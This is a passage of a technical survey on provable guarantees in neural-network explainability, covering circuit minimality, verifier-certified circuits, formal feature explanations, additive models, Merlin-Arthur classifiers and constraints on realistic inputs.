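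Some of the questions are manageable in practice. The local problems in NP can be translated into SAT, so a solver may handle many of them, but this translation is not available for the global sufficient circuit. Checking whether you can remove neurons in a group of ten from a network takes at most 1,024 runs per input, one for each subset. It is also easy to find neurons that are active on every picture in one set and inactive on every picture in another, by running the network on all the pictures and recording which neurons are active.

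### Four meanings of "minimal"

Adolfi and colleagues looked for a weaker property that is always easy to obtain. A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place this at the bottom of a scale with four levels, which they illustrate with a small network. It has two yes/no inputs and six nodes:

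v1 = x2,  v2 = v3 = x1,  v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2,  v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. v2 and v3 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output always equals x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 for all four inputs.

| Circuit | Strongest property it has | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Quasi-minimal | Removing v1 breaks it, but removing v6 does not |
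| {v1, v2, v3} | Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together does not |
| {v2, v4} | Subset-minimal | No proper subset is faithful, but {v1} is smaller |
| {v1} | Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes |

"Cardinally minimal" means "smallest". The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which Hadad and colleagues give as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

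For sufficient reasons, local minimality and subset-minimality coincide, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are fixed. They can differ for circuits, because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, {v1} is faithful, {v1, v2} is not, and {v1, v2, v3} is faithful again because v2 and v3 cancel each other. A method that removes one node at a time gets stuck at {v1, v2, v3}, even though v2 and v3 could be removed together.

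A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail. The search puts the neurons in any order and removes them from the start of that order. The network works with no neurons removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. To find that neuron, the search removes the first half and runs the rest. If the remaining circuit works, the search continues among the later neurons, and if it fails, among the earlier ones. Each run halves the range, so a network with 1,000 neurons needs about ten runs for one input.

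In the six-node example, suppose the removal order is v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1. Removing the first three nodes leaves {v1, v2, v3}, which works. Removing v3 as well leaves {v1, v2}, which fails. The search returns {v1, v2, v3}, with v3 as the breaking point. In the opposite order, the circuit left after removing v1, v2 and v3 fails, and so does the one left after removing only v1. The search returns the whole network, with v1 as the breaking point.

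Both answers satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee is weak. The user learns of one neuron that matters to the circuit but learns nothing about the others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing an order that tends to produce smaller circuits, for example by using gradients, but this does not change the guarantee.

Stronger guarantees require more checks. Hadad and colleagues show that passing over the components repeatedly until no single one can be removed always produces a locally minimal circuit. For 1,000 components, this takes about 500,000 checks in the worst case. That is slow for a large model, but the total time is still polynomial if each check takes polynomial time.

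### Does complexity explain the failures?

Adolfi and colleagues use their theorems to explain why circuit discovery has had mixed results. Conmy's procedure runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve problems they proved hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the same useful properties. They argue that this accounts for circuits that aren't faithful on all inputs, circuits with unnecessary parts, and results that vary between tasks. In their overview, they write that the theory "explains" interpretability illusions. When discussing their results, they write more cautiously that the gap between local and global complexity "partly explains" them, and they conjecture that a similar gap exists for other kinds of circuit.

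The complexity classes are proved. The link to the experiments is an interpretation, and it has several weaknesses.

The theorem about minimal circuits concerns circuits of at most k neurons, whereas Conmy's procedure accepts a circuit of whatever size is left at the end. Adolfi and colleagues list the problem without a size limit as open, even for a single known input. So their results don't rule out a fast method that always returns a subset-minimal circuit.

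Computational hardness also doesn't explain why Shi and colleagues found circuits with unnecessary edges. Their minimality test removes single edges, and repeated passes can eliminate every edge that is removable by itself, in polynomial time on known inputs. Such a search could have found these edges before the circuits were published. The circuits also came from papers about particular tasks and served as benchmarks for Conmy's procedure, so a limit on that procedure can't explain their faults.

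The equivalence failures occurred on examples of the task for which researchers had proposed the circuits, so they are not cases of a circuit that works on its own task but fails on other inputs. A perfectly faithful circuit always exists, since the whole network is one. The researchers accepted some loss of accuracy to get a smaller circuit, which may have been sensible.

The illusions arise because a finite set of tests doesn't determine what a circuit does on other inputs, which would be true even if P equalled NP. The theorem gives a reason why this problem is hard to fix, since searching for a small circuit that is right on every input belongs to a higher complexity class than searching for one that is right on the inputs at hand. Running time doesn't explain the 85 perfect circuits for XOR either, since Méloux and colleagues had enough computing power to list them all.

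As the previous section noted, trained networks may be easier to analyze than the worst-case networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept this objection in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that if a network had many redundant circuits, one would be easier to find, but there would be several competing explanations. Méloux's small networks have this kind of redundancy.

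The theorems are more convincing as a limit on what any future method can guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest sufficient circuit of a neural network, even for one input.

### Checking a circuit with a verifier

Hadad and colleagues give up speed and ask for a proof. They use neural network verifiers, programs that take a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and either prove that the condition always holds or find a counterexample. A verifier normally examines one network, whereas faithfulness compares a circuit with the network it came from. They therefore join the two into a single larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. The full network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, the components outside the circuit are fixed at constant values α, and the combined network outputs both results. The verifier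 then has to prove that

∀z in Z: |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ,

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, Z is a continuous region of inputs and δ is a tolerance.

For the loan network, f_C could be the circuit that keeps only unit a and fixes b at its mean of 3/4. If δ is 0.3 and Z contains all eight applicants, the verifier returns the applicant who has only an income, for whom the network outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 0.75. If Z instead contains only applicants with collateral, the outputs differ by at most 0.25, so the verifier certifies the circuit for that group.

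A different encoding deals with the choice of patching values by running the circuit on a fixed input and the full network on another input z. Components outside the circuit take their values from the run on z. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's original output for every z in the region. Unit a fails this test for the applicant with all three features, because b is 0 for some other applicants and the output then drops from 1 to 0. A circuit that passes doesn't depend on a choice between patching with zeros and patching with averages, at least within the region, which answers much of Miller and colleagues' complaint.

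The experiments used networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the steering of a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and, for the other networks, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. Each circuit had to match the network on three images and on all slightly altered versions of them. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of one-at-a-time removal. Before dropping a component, the sampling version checked only the three images, while the certified version used the verifier to check all the altered versions as well. "Robust" in the table means the verifier could certify the finished circuit.

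| Dataset | Components in network | Sampling: size, time | Sampling: robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust because the method drops a component only when the verifier has proved that the circuit stays robust without it. They are only slightly larger than the uncertified circuits, which usually failed, with one to three extra components on average. However, a certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for an uncertified one.

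The comparison slightly overstates the certified method's advantage. The sampling version used three images and no information about the region around them. Testing a few hundred altered images as well would have taken seconds and might have produced much better circuits, though without a proof.

The results for patching were similar. Verifiers could certify 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. Circuits found using a verifier were about the same size but took between 3 and 90 minutes each. For CIFAR-10, they kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. The circuits from zero and mean ablation were nearly as large, so the verifier did not cause the large size. Circuits this large may be provably faithful, but they explain very little.

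For classifiers, the certificate covers only the score that the network gives to the correct class. The circuit could keep this score within δ and still give a higher score to another class, which would change the prediction. Someone who needs the circuit to predict the same class would have to verify that instead.

### Proving that a circuit is small

Hadad and colleagues can also prove minimality under certain conditions. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, then trying to remove each component once, one at a time, produces a subset-minimal circuit, as the same procedure does for sufficient reasons. They show that this condition holds for circuits that are robust to changes in both the input and the patching values, if the region of patching values contains the region of inputs and the network's activations can be freely combined. Activations can be freely combined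 if, whenever one component takes some value on one input and another component takes some value on a different input, a single input can produce both values.

This condition is hard to meet. It fails in the six-node network because v2 and v3 are always equal, so no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. It also fails for any network with two neurons that are each sometimes active but never active together. The proof of subset-minimality may therefore not apply to many trained networks, although the certificates of faithfulness don't depend on it.

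When the condition does hold, blocking sets can be used to limit how far a circuit could be from the smallest. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the network unfaithful to its original behaviour. If a circuit contained no member of some blocking set, the network would stay faithful with that whole group removed, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, just as every sufficient reason must contain a member of every contrastive reason. The smallest set of components that includes a member of each blocking set found so far therefore gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the bound is 12 and a certified circuit has 12 components, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

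Hadad and colleagues tried this for 50 images on the MNIST network, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits found by one-at-a-time removal met the bound exactly, so they were the smallest possible under these conditions. Removal alone could not have proved this. The binary search was fastest but returned larger circuits.

### From 31 neurons to a language model

The MNIST network has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The largest of the four networks, for traffic signs, has about 273,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes Hadad and colleagues list. They report that verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge. All major current language models are transformers or closely related architectures.

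Circuit discovery without proofs has scaled to much larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied their method to models with up to 9 billion parameters, about 33,000 times as many as the traffic-sign network. They also mention an earlier method that learned which edges to remove from a model with 13 billion parameters. They most want to connect the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are far more numerous than the 8 to 72 components of the networks with certified circuits.

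At that scale, even patching takes too long, because most patching methods must estimate the effect of each candidate connection. Yin and colleagues instead run the model once on a set of texts, record the activations, and use sparse linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of a few earlier ones. The components that help with the prediction become its parents in the circuit. On 16 synthetic tasks with known circuits and on the indirect-object task, this method was about as accurate as methods based on interventions, and much faster.

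Accuracy on synthetic tasks is useful evidence because the right answer is known. But the regression doesn't measure whether the circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour, and two components may be correlated because a third drives both. Yin and colleagues describe their circuits as a map of the strongest dependencies and say that methods that directly maximise faithfulness offer guarantees that theirs does not. Even those methods maximise faithfulness only on a chosen set of texts, so they don't prove anything about other texts.

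## Which guaranteed explanations can be computed for real models?

The networks with certified circuits had at most about 273,000 parameters. Researchers have proved that sets of input features suffice to determine the predictions of networks about 60 times as large, but they usually had to weaken the claim, accept a longer explanation or use a special kind of model.

### Removing features one at a time

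Most of these proofs come from the deletion algorithm, which frees each fixed feature in turn and fixes it again only if a solver finds a counterexample. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), testing income, collateral and the guarantor in that order left the features {1,3} fixed.

One pass is enough to make the result subset-minimal. Income had to stay because (0,1,1) was a counterexample when only collateral and the guarantor were fixed. It remains a counterexample after collateral is freed, because it still agrees with (1,1,1) on the guarantor.

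The algorithm doesn't always return a smallest reason. For example, the bank gives 5 points for income, 3 for collateral and 2 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves applicants with at least 4 points. For an applicant with all three assets and a clean record, income and the clean record are enough to guarantee approval. But if the algorithm tries dropping income first, it will drop it, because she still has 5 points without it. It then has to keep all three remaining features, because her score could fall to 2 without the collateral, 3 without the guarantor, or 1 with a missed payment.

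The algorithm makes one solver call per feature. Finding a smallest reason for a general neural network can take exponentially many calls in the number of features, so most researchers look for subset-minimal reasons instead.

### From three features to 784 pixels

For neural networks, the solver is a verifier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the leading family of verifiers, which compute provable bounds on the value of each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the fixed features suffice. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the verifier picks a ReLU unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so users set a time limit. The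 deletion algorithm needs one verifier call per pixel, or 784 calls for a handwritten digit from MNIST.

Two early efforts were Bassan and Katz's *Towards Formal XAI* (2023) and Wu and colleagues' VeriX (2023). *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bassan and Katz reused results from earlier calls and proved bounds on the size of the explanation. A later version of VeriX, VeriX+, makes fewer calls by testing pixels in groups. If a group can't be removed from the explanation, VeriX+ splits it in half and tries again.

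Bassan and Katz let the free features take any value. VeriX and most later tools let each free pixel change only by a small amount ε. The pixels in the explanation then guarantee the prediction only as long as no other pixel gets lighter or darker by more than, say, 5% of the full range. This is much weaker than sufficiency in the loan example, since it doesn't cover larger changes such as erasing a stroke of the digit. The size of the explanation also depends on ε. If no change within ε can alter the prediction, the empty set is a valid explanation.

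The length of an explanation depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders on a small traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order, 357 with VeriX+'s and 352 with their own, which starts with the pixels that seem least able to change the prediction. One subset-minimal explanation can therefore be twice as long as another for the same prediction. Boumazouza and colleagues note that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

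*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX, an early tool, failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer, though it did well on medical data. The paper's own method returns logical formulas, some of them hundreds of megabytes in size. Depth seems to be less of an obstacle for VeriX. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), VeriX's running time grew only moderately with the number of layers.

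### Merging neurons and freeing pixels in groups

Checking a smaller network can make each verification call faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) builds one by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the merged network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class scores highest across the whole range, the proof also holds for the original. Otherwise, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original's prediction changes too, the pixel must stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some neurons again and retries.

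In a toy example, feature 3 alone is enough to determine the prediction. When three hidden neurons are merged into one, the predicted class scores between 17 and 59 and the other class between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that feature 3 is enough. When only two of the neurons are merged, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which prove it because they don't overlap.

The table compares average times per image with those of Anchors, which doesn't use a verifier.

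| Dataset | Deletion on the full network | Deletion with merging | Anchors | Anchors explanations that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 0.56 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1.17 s | 3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 0.14 s | 17% |

Merging saves 36% to 56% of the time, but a proof for one traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. Users can stop early because the set of fixed pixels is sufficient at every stage and only gets smaller. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the set contained 204 pixels on average with merging and 409 without.

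Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, instead reduces the number of calls by freeing many pixels at once. Pixels that pass separate tests can't always be freed together safely. For the applicant (1,1,1), either collateral or the guarantor can be freed, but not both. FAME therefore adds up the most that freeing each feature could lower the score. In the points example, the applicant has 6 points more than she needs. Freeing the guarantor could lower her score by 2, collateral by 3, a missed payment by 4 and income by 5. Any group with a total of at most 6 can be freed together, so FAME frees collateral and the guarantor in one step, which leaves the smallest reason.

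For a neural network, FAME estimates these costs from linear bounds on the output. The bounds usually overstate the costs, so every set FAME returns is sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME fixed 322 pixels on average and took 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ fixed 338 and took 185 seconds. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger (333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+), contrary to Boumazouza and colleagues' claim that FAME consistently produces smaller ones.

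### A network with 17 million parameters

The largest network with verified feature explanations as of October 2026 seems to be one of De Palma and colleagues' image classifiers, which has seven layers, 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLU units. During ordinary deletion on this network, the verifier had 60 seconds per call and never found a counterexample, so every pixel in the explanation was kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

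De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure. When a call times out, they label the pixel "unknown" and leave it free in later calls. Leaving more pixels free makes it easier to find a change that flips the prediction. The final explanation fixes both the unknown pixels and those for which the verifier found a counterexample. Each row of the table is an average over three images.

| Dataset | Procedure | Pixels fixed | With a counterexample | Unknown | Time per image |
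|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST | Changed | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The explanations are sufficient within ε, but nobody has shown that they are minimal. An MNIST explanation that fixes 58% of the pixels doesn't tell a reader much. The pixels with counterexamples are more informative, and in one digit they formed a recognisable change of shape. But a counterexample may also depend on changes to unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the explanation must include the pixel. In the paper's nine-feature illustration, ordinary deletion proves that feature 8 is free to vary, while the changed procedure finds a counterexample for it.

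The algorithm gets much of its speed by reusing the altered image that came closest to flipping the prediction in the last test. When it frees another pixel, it starts from that image and varies only the new pixel. On the smallest MNIST network, the full method took 21 seconds per image, compared with 65 for testing pixels in groups and 183 for testing them one by one. On the largest network, testing groups was slower than testing single pixels, probably because most groups contained a pixel that couldn't be freed.

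This network was also an unusually favourable case, because its designers had trained it to be provably robust to small changes. Boumazouza and colleagues report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) covers a small residual network on MNIST. All of these are image classifiers. Yin and colleagues searched for circuits, without proofs, in language models with up to 9 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as De Palma and colleagues' largest network.

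### Networks that add up their features

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The greedy algorithm that finds smallest sufficient reasons for additive models uses the largest amount by which each feature could lower the total. This amount is hard to compute exactly when a feature can take any value in a range. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, noticed that the algorithm only needs to rank the features by this amount. If the largest possible drop is between 4.8 and 5.2 points for income and between 2.5 and 3.4 for collateral, income ranks higher whatever the exact figures. A verifier narrows these intervals, working on one small network at a time, until none of them overlap.

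The algorithm then frees features in order, starting with the least important. A binary search finds the point in this order beyond which the prediction could change. For 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model instead of 30. The table gives the average number of features and the average time, with ordinary deletion for comparison.

| Dataset | Smallest reason | Deletion, arbitrary order | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity |
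|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

For the breast cancer data, a doctor might find an explanation with 4 features useful but not one with 16. On the credit data, a good order already gave explanations almost as short, and on the home-loan data the new algorithm was the slowest of the three.

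People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve from sampled points. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call in their algorithm with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% of the explanations for the credit data and 25% for the home-loan data were sufficient. The algorithm frees as many features as it can, so it tends to stop close to the point where the prediction changes. This may be why small sampling errors made so many explanations insufficient.

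This approach works only if the bank uses an additive model. Such a model can't represent a rule that approves applicants with exactly one of two features, because under that rule the effect of each feature depends on the other.

### Explaining the average record

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues make explanations tractable for any model that runs in polynomial time, neural networks included, by asking about the average input instead of a particular one. The value of a set of features S is

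v(S) = average over x of P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S),

where x and z both come from the same distribution. An explanation must reach v(S) ≥ δ. For the loan rule, with all eight applicants equally likely, the values are as follows. Collateral and a guarantor are interchangeable here.

| Features in S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Collateral | 0.56 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 0.63 |
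| Income | 0.81 |
| Income and collateral | 0.88 |
| All three | 1 |

Adding a feature to S never lowers v. Applicants who agree on S form a group. If a share p of a group gets approved, two random members of the group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². One more feature splits the group into subgroups whose approval rates average to p. Because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, its average over the subgroups is at least its value for the whole group.

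Fixing collateral still lowers precision for refused applicants who have collateral, but raises precision from 3/8 to 1/2 for approved ones. Over all applicants, the total gain is at least as large as the total loss.

This is why greedy deletion works again. With δ = 0.8, it frees collateral (leaving v at 0.88) and then the guarantor (leaving v at 0.81). It keeps income, because freeing that too would lower v to 0.53. In general, once no single feature can be freed, no larger group can be either, because freeing more features never raises v. The result still depends on the order in which features are tried. When δ is below 1, a model can have exponentially many subset-minimal global reasons, whereas the strict version has only one.

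A program can compute v on a fixed dataset by comparing pairs of records, so it needs only the model's outputs on those records. Even then, finding a subset-minimal reason for one prediction is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over the dataset. In the loan example, income scores 0.81, but only one in four applicants with an income gets the same decision as the refused applicant (1,0,0). The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset. If every record has a different income, income alone gets a perfect score of 1 for any model, because each record is compared only with itself. Users of this method should probably group numerical features into intervals first.

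For smallest explanations, Bassan and colleagues prove only an approximation guarantee. Their algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the value most. For contrastive reasons, the result is at most about ln(n) times the smallest possible size, where n is the number of records. They call this factor a constant because the dataset is fixed, but for 10,000 records it is about 9, which would allow 27 features when three are enough. The bound for sufficient reasons has an extra term that depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already present. In the loan example, collateral adds 1/32 alone but 1/8 once income and the guarantor are known, so an algorithm that starts with no features can underestimate its value. Both bounds assume independent features, which is rarely true of real records. For explanations of a single prediction, no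 polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP.

### Guarantees from sampling

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations*, explain single predictions using only the model's outputs. Their algorithm treats the model as if it were a decision tree but computes only the branch that the instance follows. The features tested on that branch form the explanation. They prove that the explanation is short and precise for most instances drawn uniformly at random, provided that the model's predictions typically have short explanations. The hardness results for single instances still hold, because they concern the worst case. However, an unusual bank customer could still get a poor explanation, and bank customers aren't distributed uniformly.

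*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised smoothing to guarantee that the important pixels in a saliency map stay important under small changes to the image. The general idea is to add random noise to an image many times, draw a map for each copy, and call a pixel important if it ranks among the highest in most of the maps. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and a pixel ranks high in 90% of the copies. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A theorem then implies that the pixel stays important under any change to the image whose Euclidean length is below 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length is about 0.0014 per pixel. Since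 the 90% is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

Smoothing needs no proof about the network's internals, so it can be used on networks too large for a verifier. However, it proves only that the smoothed map is stable, and a map that never changed would get a perfect certificate even if it didn't describe the model accurately. The guarantee addresses maps that change too easily, but it doesn't help with methods like guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the model's weights are randomised.

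### Training a classifier with a helper and a deceiver

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) build the explanation into the model. Their classifier, Arthur, receives only a few features of each input. One feature selector, Merlin, picks features that help Arthur give the right class, and another, Morgana, picks features that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which selector sent the features, and can answer "don't know".

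Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could always send a piece of sea for boats and a piece of sky for islands. Arthur would then classify perfectly from features that carry no information about the class. Morgana breaks this code by sending the sky from a boat picture, so training pushes Merlin towards features that distinguish boats from islands.

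The guarantee concerns the average precision of Merlin's features, meaning the probability that another input containing the same features belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's features, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong class out of Arthur, each measured on the class where it is higher. Then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

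B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α compares Morgana's success at finding misleading features with Merlin's success at finding the same features in the class where they help, and κ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. If both error rates are 5% and B, α and κ all equal 1, the precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 6 instead, the bound drops to 0.71.

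Both error rates can be measured on test data, but in practice κ can't. Wäldchen and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show why κ matters. Class A has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of all six fruits. Class B has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, which fails on only two of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on those two. Both error rates are therefore 1/7. Yet every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is 1/2. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a false guarantee that the precision is at least 0.71. The true κ is 6, which gives the correct bound of 0.36.

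The theorem also assumes two classes and exactly one correct class for each input. Wäldchen and colleagues further assume that κ and 1/α stay small on real data. They conjecture that Merlin would have trouble finding features with a large κ even if a dataset contained them. A weak Morgana would make the features look better than they are, so an auditor needs a Morgana at least as capable as Merlin. For tables with few columns, Morgana can try every set of features of a given size. With 14 features, there are 3,432 sets of seven.

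The bound was tested on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The true precision was estimated from other images that contained the same pixels. One feature of a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound was always below the estimate, and came close to it when Merlin could send many pixels. This supports the assumptions about κ and α, but only for two pairs of digits and with few matching images per feature.

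Another experiment used census records to train a classifier that accepted only men. Merlin could send one feature per person and was penalised for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin learned to signal sex in code, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. With Morgana and a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to sending "sex", which exposed the discrimination. With Morgana and a heavy penalty, Merlin stopped sending "sex", but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex.

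This precision refers to the true class of an input, not to the output of an existing model. A bank couldn't use the method to explain its current credit model. It would have to train a new classifier, which might be less accurate.

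## Do guarantees answer the questions people ask?

A proof about a bank's model can be correct in every detail and still fail to answer an applicant's question.

### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient reason has to keep the prediction the same for every completion, including completions that describe no possible person. This can make it longer than it needs to be. The following model, a variant of an example from Yu and colleagues, predicts from census records whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year:

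1. If the person is married, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict no.
3. Otherwise, predict yes.

The model predicts no for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The only subset-minimal sufficient reason for this prediction consists of marital status, relationship and sex. Relationship has to be included because of one kind of counterexample, a separated husband, to whom the second line doesn't apply. This counterexample never occurs in the records, where every husband is married.

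We can instead count only inputs that obey two rules: husbands are married, and men who are not in a family are separated. Sex and marital status then suffice, because a separated man can't be a husband. Sex and relationship also suffice, because a man who is not in a family can't be married. The rules therefore replace one explanation of three features with two explanations of two features each.

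Contrastive reasons get longer when the rules are applied. Without the rules, changing the man's marital status is enough to flip the prediction, but this produces a married man who is not in a family. With the rules, marital status and relationship have to change together, which makes him a married husband. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, such rules can only shorten the smallest sufficient reasons and lengthen the smallest contrastive ones. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient reason, first with all inputs allowed and then with only those that obey rules extracted from the data.

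| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

Some individual explanations changed much more. One smallest sufficient reason fell from 17 features to 2, and one smallest contrastive reason grew from 1 feature to 15. With the rules, computing a sufficient reason took an average of 82 milliseconds instead of 80 for boosted trees, and 152 instead of 196 for the networks. For tables of data, then, the rules are a good answer to the complaint about impossible inputs, as long as they are true.

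### A detector for realistic inputs

Nobody can write down if-then rules that separate photographs from random pixels. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a decision tree that sorts images into zeros and ones. A set of pixels may suffice for every image of a zero or a one and still have a counterexample that contains part of a cat. They therefore add a second model, a detector π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S is now a sufficient reason for an instance v if

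∀x: if x agrees with v on S and π(x) = 1, then f(x) = f(v).

A contrastive reason likewise needs a changed input that the detector accepts. But recognising a realistic image may be harder than telling a zero from a one, so the detector may have to be a neural network even when the classifier is a small decision tree. The table shows how adding such a detector to a simple classifier affects three of Barceló's queries.

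| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial → NP-complete | Polynomial → NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete → Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial → Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial → #P-complete | #P-complete → #P-complete |

The entries to the right of the arrows all match those for neural networks. A trivial classifier that outputs 1 for the instance and 0 for everything else shows why. Every other input is a counterexample unless the detector rejects it. If the detector accepts exactly those inputs for which some network g gives a different output than it gives for the instance, a set of features suffices for the trivial classifier exactly when it suffices for g. Explaining the trivial classifier with this detector is therefore at least as hard as explaining g.

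If the classifier is already a neural network, adding a neural detector leaves the complexity class unchanged, because one larger network can do both jobs. Amir and colleagues call such a class of models self-aligned, and decision trees are self-aligned too. We can attach a copy of the classifier to every leaf where the detector accepts, and let every other leaf repeat the decision for the instance, so that unrealistic inputs can never be counterexamples. Two trees with 100 leaves each give a tree with at most 10,000 leaves. Amir and colleagues extend this to decision diagrams whose branches merge. That seems too strong, because it is NP-complete to decide whether two such diagrams ever both output 1 on the same input, and a fast way to find contrastive reasons with a diagram as detector would also solve that problem quickly.

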